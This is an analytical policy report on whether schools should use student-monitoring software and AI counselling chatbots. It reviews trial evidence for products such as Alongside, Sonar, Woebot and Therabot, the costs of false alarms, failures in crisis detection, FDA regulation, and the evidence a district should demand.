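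To test whether a monitor reduces harm to children, a state could introduce it in schools in random order and compare those that start this year with those that start next year. The main measure could be suicide attempts that lead to medical attention, which about 2.5% of high school students report each year. Detecting a 25% fall in these attempts would take about 8,600 pupils in each group, or several times as many if the state assigns whole schools. A large state could enrol that many. Deaths couldn't be the main measure, because detecting a 25% fall in suicides would take more than 5 million pupils in each group for a year. The schools that wait should keep their usual counselling and tip lines, and pupils in both groups should answer the same confidential survey. England could run such a trial too, and has more reason to because its planned certification scheme leaves monitors out.

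### How many false alarms one real case is worth

The consequences of a false alarm can range from an awkward chat to an encounter with the police. The four teenagers at Kenwood High School say that police handcuffed them after a false alarm over a snack. When Gaggle flagged a short story by Bryn Foster, a pupil in Vancouver, the principal called her in, and she thought it "a bit much" but was glad the school was being careful. A counsellor there even likes false alarms because they give her a chance to meet pupils she doesn't know. Parents often say that any number of false alarms is worth it to save one child, but that is harder to accept when some lead to more than a chat.

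The acceptable ratio therefore depends on the response. If helping one child at real risk does 50 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, a school can accept up to 50 false alarms for each real case. A district might set limits like these:

| What follows the alert | False alarms it might accept for each real case |
|---|---|
| A counsellor talks to the pupil in private | 50 |
| The school phones the parents | 10 |
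| Police visit the home at night | 2 |
| Arrest or involuntary hospitalisation | None on the strength of an alert alone |

People will disagree about the right numbers, which also depend on the child. A call home is usually harmless, but when Durham, North Carolina, tried Gaggle, an advocate told the school board that an alert about self-harm had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. The board later voted to stop using Gaggle. The first monitor in the example, with about six false alarms for each real case, would be accurate enough for a private talk or a call to parents, but not for sending the police. The district could still send an officer when a counsellor has read the message and believes a child has already taken pills.

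A true alert also doesn't always prevent harm. If a timely response prevents serious harm in one of every 20 real cases, the 80 true alerts in the example protect four children. The system also raises 495 false alarms, or about 124 for each child protected. That may well be worthwhile if children who are wrongly flagged are treated gently.

The sum leaves out pupils who never set off an alert. Zoe Reiland, a pupil in Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal, even questions about her period, on her school laptop when she learned about Gaggle. Surveys in the randomised rollout could ask pupils whether they still look up health questions and whether they would tell an adult at school if they were in trouble. If fewer monitored pupils would tell an adult, the monitoring may be discouraging conversations that would have revealed the cases it misses.

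## What an AI counsellor must show

The main attraction of an AI counsellor is that a child who won't tell any adult they are in trouble may still tell a chatbot at night. This is also the main danger, because nobody else may see what the child wrote.

### What schools can buy

Schools can choose between three kinds of service. In a scripted programme, people write every reply in advance and the software picks one. In a generative chatbot, a language model composes each reply, so nobody reads it before the pupil does. In a supervised service, a person sends every message and AI only helps draft it.

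About 200 schools in 19 American states use Alongside, which mixes scripts with generative text. Its chatbot, a cartoon llama called Kiwi, teaches pupils from fourth to twelfth grade how to cope with problems such as exam stress and arguments with friends. According to Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026), the company says that clinicians write all the chatbot's prompts, and it claims better wellbeing and fewer absences. The chat closes if a pupil sends more than 60 messages in three hours.

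Sonar is a supervised service that reaches more than 25,000 young people in nine states. Pupils text with coaches who have a relevant degree and 40 to 60 hours of training but are not licensed clinicians. In a busy hour a coach may have 30 or more conversations open, which leaves two minutes or less for each, though not all need attention at once. Common Sense Media worries that coaches may come to approve the AI's suggestions without much thought. Sonar says its partner schools made 33% fewer referrals to clinicians. That could mean pupils got help early, or that pupils who needed a clinician never reached one. No peer-reviewed study has tested the service.

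Wysa sells a children's version with human oversight through schools and health boards, mostly in the UK. It is separate from the Wysa app that anyone can download, so tests of one are weak evidence about the other. NPR's *Welcome to the 'Wild West' of AI in schools* (2026) describes a more unusual product, a chatbot called Jordan that a small group of pupils at an alternative school in Dayton, Ohio, used for a few weeks. Jordan plays a teenager who has stopped caring about school, and the pupils try to help him.

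### Why schools want them

According to the newsletter Duo Discover, American schools have one counsellor for every 376 pupils, while the counsellors' professional association recommends one for every 250. Waits for specialist care can be long. *Challenges in Implementing a Mobile AI Chatbot Intervention for Depression Among Youth* (Fujita, Yano and colleagues, 2025) reports that in October 2023 more than 120 patients aged 12 to 18 were waiting for a psychiatric appointment at one hospital in Yokohama, Japan, and that the wait was eight months.

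More counsellors wouldn't reach every pupil, because some are ashamed to ask for help or want to solve their problems themselves. Sonar says that 77% of its users write late at night or early in the morning, when no school counsellor is at work. Many teenagers already discuss their problems with general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which Common Sense Media rates as unsafe for this purpose.

These are good reasons to look for something better than what pupils have now, but they don't show that an AI counsellor is better.

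### Trials with teenagers

The best trial with under-18s tested a version of Woebot, a scripted chatbot app. In *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment*, Gleason, Flom and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 141 patients aged 13 to 17 at an American children's hospital to either the app or four hour-long online group sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). CBT is a standard treatment that teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Over four weeks, average depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 24, fell from 10.7 to 8.8 with the app and from 11.2 to 9.4 with the group sessions.

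The researchers wanted to show that the app was no more than 2 points worse than the group sessions, and the results met that standard. App users finished 0.67 points better off, with a 95% range from 2.30 points better to 0.96 points worse. But 2 points was a generous margin, because patients in the group sessions improved by only about 1.7 points. Even if the sessions had caused all of that improvement, an app that did nothing would have been within 2 points of them. Families tend to seek treatment when symptoms are at their worst, so some patients in both groups would have improved anyway. The trial had no third group that received neither treatment, so nobody can tell how much either one helped.

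The trial has other weaknesses. Employees of Woebot's maker co-wrote the paper, the trial enrolled 141 patients instead of the planned 260, and 28% of them had no complete final depression score. The trial also shows very little about emergencies. The researchers excluded anyone who had a suicide plan or had attempted suicide in the past year, and the app's safety system went off only three times. One patient had mentioned "dyed" hair, one wanted a gift card, and one was asking for help for a friend.

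Evidence on a product that schools can buy is weaker. In *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth*, Cohen, Rapoport and colleagues (2025) followed pupils aged 10 to 18 in five schools in Texas and New Mexico, with no comparison group. Of 3,419 eligible pupils, 1,114 agreed to share their data and filled in the first questionnaires. The main results cover only 43 pupils after one month and 85 after three, because most of the others never had a full chat or didn't answer again.

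Average distress fell by 1.9 points on a 40-point scale in the first month. Over three months it fell by 0.6 points, a drop that could easily be due to chance. By then ten of the 85 pupils had improved by a clinically significant amount and nine had got worse by as much. Pupils who started out very distressed improved more, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. Pupils chatted for an average of only about 18 minutes over the three months. The company collected the data and its staff helped write the paper, so Common Sense Media is too generous in calling this evidence independent.

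Teenagers may not want such an app. Fujita and colleagues tried to test a Japanese chatbot with patients aged 12 to 18 on psychiatric waiting lists. Of 96 eligible patients, eight were interested, three consented and none produced usable data. The researchers also asked for weekly online interviews, voice recordings and a diary written with a special pen, and these demands, rather than the chatbot, may have put patients off.

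Studies differ on what these products improve. A meta-analysis of trials with teenagers and young adults found significant improvement in depression but not in anxiety or stress, according to *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025). *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial of the Flourish app with people who were not patients, in which users felt happier and less lonely but no less depressed, anxious or stressed.

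### Why the Therabot trial doesn't settle it

The most impressive results come from adults. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that after eight weeks symptoms had fallen by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in users with anxiety. These figures compare users with their own starting scores, so they overstate Therabot's effect, but users also improved much more than the comparison group.

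That comparison group was on a waiting list. People who know help is coming may put off looking for it elsewhere, whereas a pupil without an AI counsellor still has friends, teachers and perhaps a school counsellor. A trial against a waiting list also can't separate the AI's effect from the benefit of regularly sitting down to think about one's problems. Common Sense Media cites a 2024 study in which people who talked to ELIZA, a decades-old chatbot, improved more than users of a purpose-built therapy chatbot.

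Adults who volunteer for a trial also differ from pupils whose school has given them an app. Most serious psychiatric conditions first appear between the ages of about 12 and 30, so a school's chatbot will sometimes be talking to a child whose illness nobody has noticed. A kind reply is the wrong response to some conditions. For example, reassurance reinforces obsessive-compulsive disorder, and treatment works by withholding it, so a chatbot that reassures a pupil with the disorder at any hour could make her worse.

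Staff also monitored every message in the Therabot trial in near real time and stepped in when necessary. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each. If 1,000 pupils used a chatbot that much and each message took ten seconds to read, reading them all would take about 90 hours a week for eight weeks. A district that bought the chatbot without this monitoring would be buying something the trial didn't test. Michael Heinz, who led the study, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health.

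### When a pupil mentions suicide

Between January and April 2026, Common Sense Media's testers had more than 3,100 exchanges with five mental health apps, including Alongside and Sonar, while posing as children aged 8 to 15. Some of these invented children said outright that they wanted to die, while others revealed it gradually or took it back. Psychiatrists at Stanford reviewed the transcripts.

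The two school products did much better than the consumer apps: when testers staged a crisis, a person contacted the child's guardian and the school within 15 minutes. In the consumer version of Wysa, a tester described vomiting to feel better and red marks on her knuckles, both signs of bulimia, but the app started its crisis procedure only when she named a laxative.

Alongside labelled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None". Common Sense Media found that the AI in school products makes the same kinds of mistake as the AI in other products, and that the school products are safer because a person is there to catch the mistakes. But a counsellor who sees "None" on her dashboard has no reason to open the conversation. The testers published no failure rate, so a district can't tell whether Alongside misses one such message in five or one in 500. TimelyCare's *Why district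 leaders need a framework for evaluating youth AI safety*, from the company that owns Alongside, uses the assessment to promote the product, so a district should read the assessment itself.

Benchmarks such as SAFE-Teen do give failure rates, but for the underlying models and not for the products schools buy.

Testers also need to check what happens when a pupil denies being at risk, as a frightened 13-year-old may well do. When Cohen and colleagues studied Alongside in 2024, the chatbot responded to a worrying message by asking the pupil whether it had understood correctly. Asking first prevents false alarms, such as over a message about dyed hair. If the pupil said yes, school staff got an email and a text at once. If she said no, one of the company's clinicians checked the conversation within 24 hours. The Woebot app alerted a clinician only if the patient confirmed being in crisis.

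### Wellbeing product or medical device

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a psychiatric condition. An app that promises to help pupils "build resilience" usually isn't one, and the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules on some low-risk products that do count as devices. Makers of the therapy software that the FDA already regulates, none of it generative, must run well-controlled clinical trials, but the maker of a wellbeing app doesn't have to run any. A chatbot sold for wellbeing could therefore have the same conversation with a depressed 15-year-old as one sold to treat depression, without its maker having to prove that it works.

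The FDA has not yet authorised any generative AI product for a mental health condition. Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*, a page from an app maker, found none among the 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list in September 2026.

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee what evidence an AI counsellor should need. The committee thought waiting lists were not ideal comparisons and wanted high-quality trials by independent investigators, according to the FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). It also wanted trials to count the emergencies a product misses. For patients aged 21 and under, it called for "a much higher evidentiary bar", with large trials involving child specialists and continuous oversight by clinicians. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records "strong discomfort"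 with young people using such products without a prescription or a clinician.

The committee can only advise, and progress since then has been slow. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of every kind. The agency would judge risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The chamber, a business lobby, supports that idea but wants the FDA to exclude software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. Reuter (2026) reported in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the discussion paper had drawn hundreds of comments by early November.

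In 2023, NICE conditionally recommended several digital CBT programmes for use in England by children and teenagers with mild to moderate anxiety or low mood, while the health service gathers more evidence. A trained practitioner supports the child throughout each programme, so a vendor can't fairly cite the decision to support a chatbot that pupils use alone.

Illinois has gone further than the FDA. A state law signed in August 2025 bars companies from offering therapy through AI and bars licensed therapists from letting AI make treatment decisions or talk to clients in their place. But it exempts self-help materials that aren't presented as therapy, so like the FDA's definition, it depends heavily on what a company says it is selling. Neither Alongside nor Sonar claims to offer therapy.

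### Should a school purchase trigger the medical standard?

Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, told the FDA's committee that the line between wellness tools and medical devices is flawed, because vulnerable users can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. The Alongside study supports her view. Alongside is meant for every pupil in a school, but 42 of the 85 pupils in the three-month results, who had used it and answered the questionnaires, already had clinically elevated distress when they signed up.

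When a teacher introduces an app in class that claims to improve wellbeing, pupils will also assume that somebody has checked it, whereas an adult who downloads the app may treat it as a toy. Michael Abrams of Public Citizen, a consumer group, argued that children shouldn't use AI therapy that works without a clinician until it has proved safe and effective in adults.

Opponents of a medical standard fear that it would remove carefully made products and leave pupils with carelessly made ones. No generative product has met the standard, so requiring it now would in effect ban them all, and pupils would still have ChatGPT. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes the wellbeing chatbot Ash, told the committee that well-designed products can help with stress and relationships at low risk, and that existing rules are enough. He has an obvious commercial interest, but Nicholas Jacobson, Therabot's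 senior researcher, also warned against allowing such tools only on prescription. Schools already teach breathing exercises and hold assemblies about stress without anyone's approval.

A school can require medical evidence, such as a trial, without waiting for the FDA to approve the product. How much evidence it requires should depend on what the product does. If pupils can write freely about their feelings and get a personal reply, some will use the product as a therapist even if it isn't marketed as one, so the school should require the evidence it would want for a treatment. A scripted lesson on sleep or exam nerves that doesn't let pupils write about their feelings needs much less.

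### Evidence that would be enough

Before a district offers an AI counsellor to all its pupils, it should have five things.

1. **A trial with pupils of the intended age.** A result for 16-year-olds doesn't cover ten-year-olds. If first scores account for 40% of the variation in later ones, about 470 pupils, assigned individually, are enough to detect a benefit of 0.2 SD. If as many fail to answer at the end as in the Woebot trial, the researchers need to recruit about 650. Alongside says it reaches more than 100,000 pupils, so it could run this trial within a year. Parents should have to opt in. In the Alongside study they could only opt out, and not one did, while 45% of the pupils asked refused to share their data.

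2. **A comparison with ordinary school support.** Pupils in the comparison group should keep their counsellor, their lessons and everything else the school offers. This is practical. Grummitt, O'Dean and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of a school-based, universal prevention programme for depression and anxiety*, compared a wellbeing course with the usual health lessons in ten Australian schools. A third group could use a general chatbot, since many pupils already do. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, included a ChatGPT group in a trial with adults.

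3. **Measured handling of crises.** Clinicians should write the test disclosures, including vague ones, slang and pupils who deny everything when asked. By the rule of three, 300 different disclosures without a miss would show that the product probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. That may be enough for a pilot in which staff read every conversation. Before wide use, when they no longer will, the district should want 3,000. A test should count as passed only when an adult has responded, and some tests should take place at night and at weekends.

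4. **A named adult who receives the alerts.** The contract should give this person's name, a deputy and a maximum response time. Covering every hour of the week takes more than four full-time staff, so most schools would have to share a team or pay the vendor for one. A school that can't arrange this could switch the chatbot off at night, but it would then lose many of the pupils it bought the product to reach.

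5. **Follow-up for dependence, over at least a school year.** Researchers should ask pupils in both groups how often they see friends and whether they would take a problem to an adult, and ask again after access ends.

Most of these trials lasted four or eight weeks, which is too short to show dependence, but there are early signs that children could become dependent. K, a pupil in Dayton, told NPR that talking to Jordan felt like texting a person, and two of the 71 teenagers who used Woebot said they missed it when the trial ended. In a British survey described in *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), 35% of children aged 9 to 17 who used chatbots said it felt like talking to a friend, as did 50% of the vulnerable children among them. *Students Who Turn to AI for Emotional Support Report Worse Mental Health* (Langreo, 2026) describes the link in its title, but unhappy pupils may simply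 be more likely to turn to AI.

The district also has to plan for the product being discontinued. Earkick and Youper, two of the five apps Common Sense Media was testing, disappeared from app stores in April 2026 without warning to their more than 3 million users. A school contract should require several months' notice and a handover to a human counsellor for every pupil who still relies on the app.
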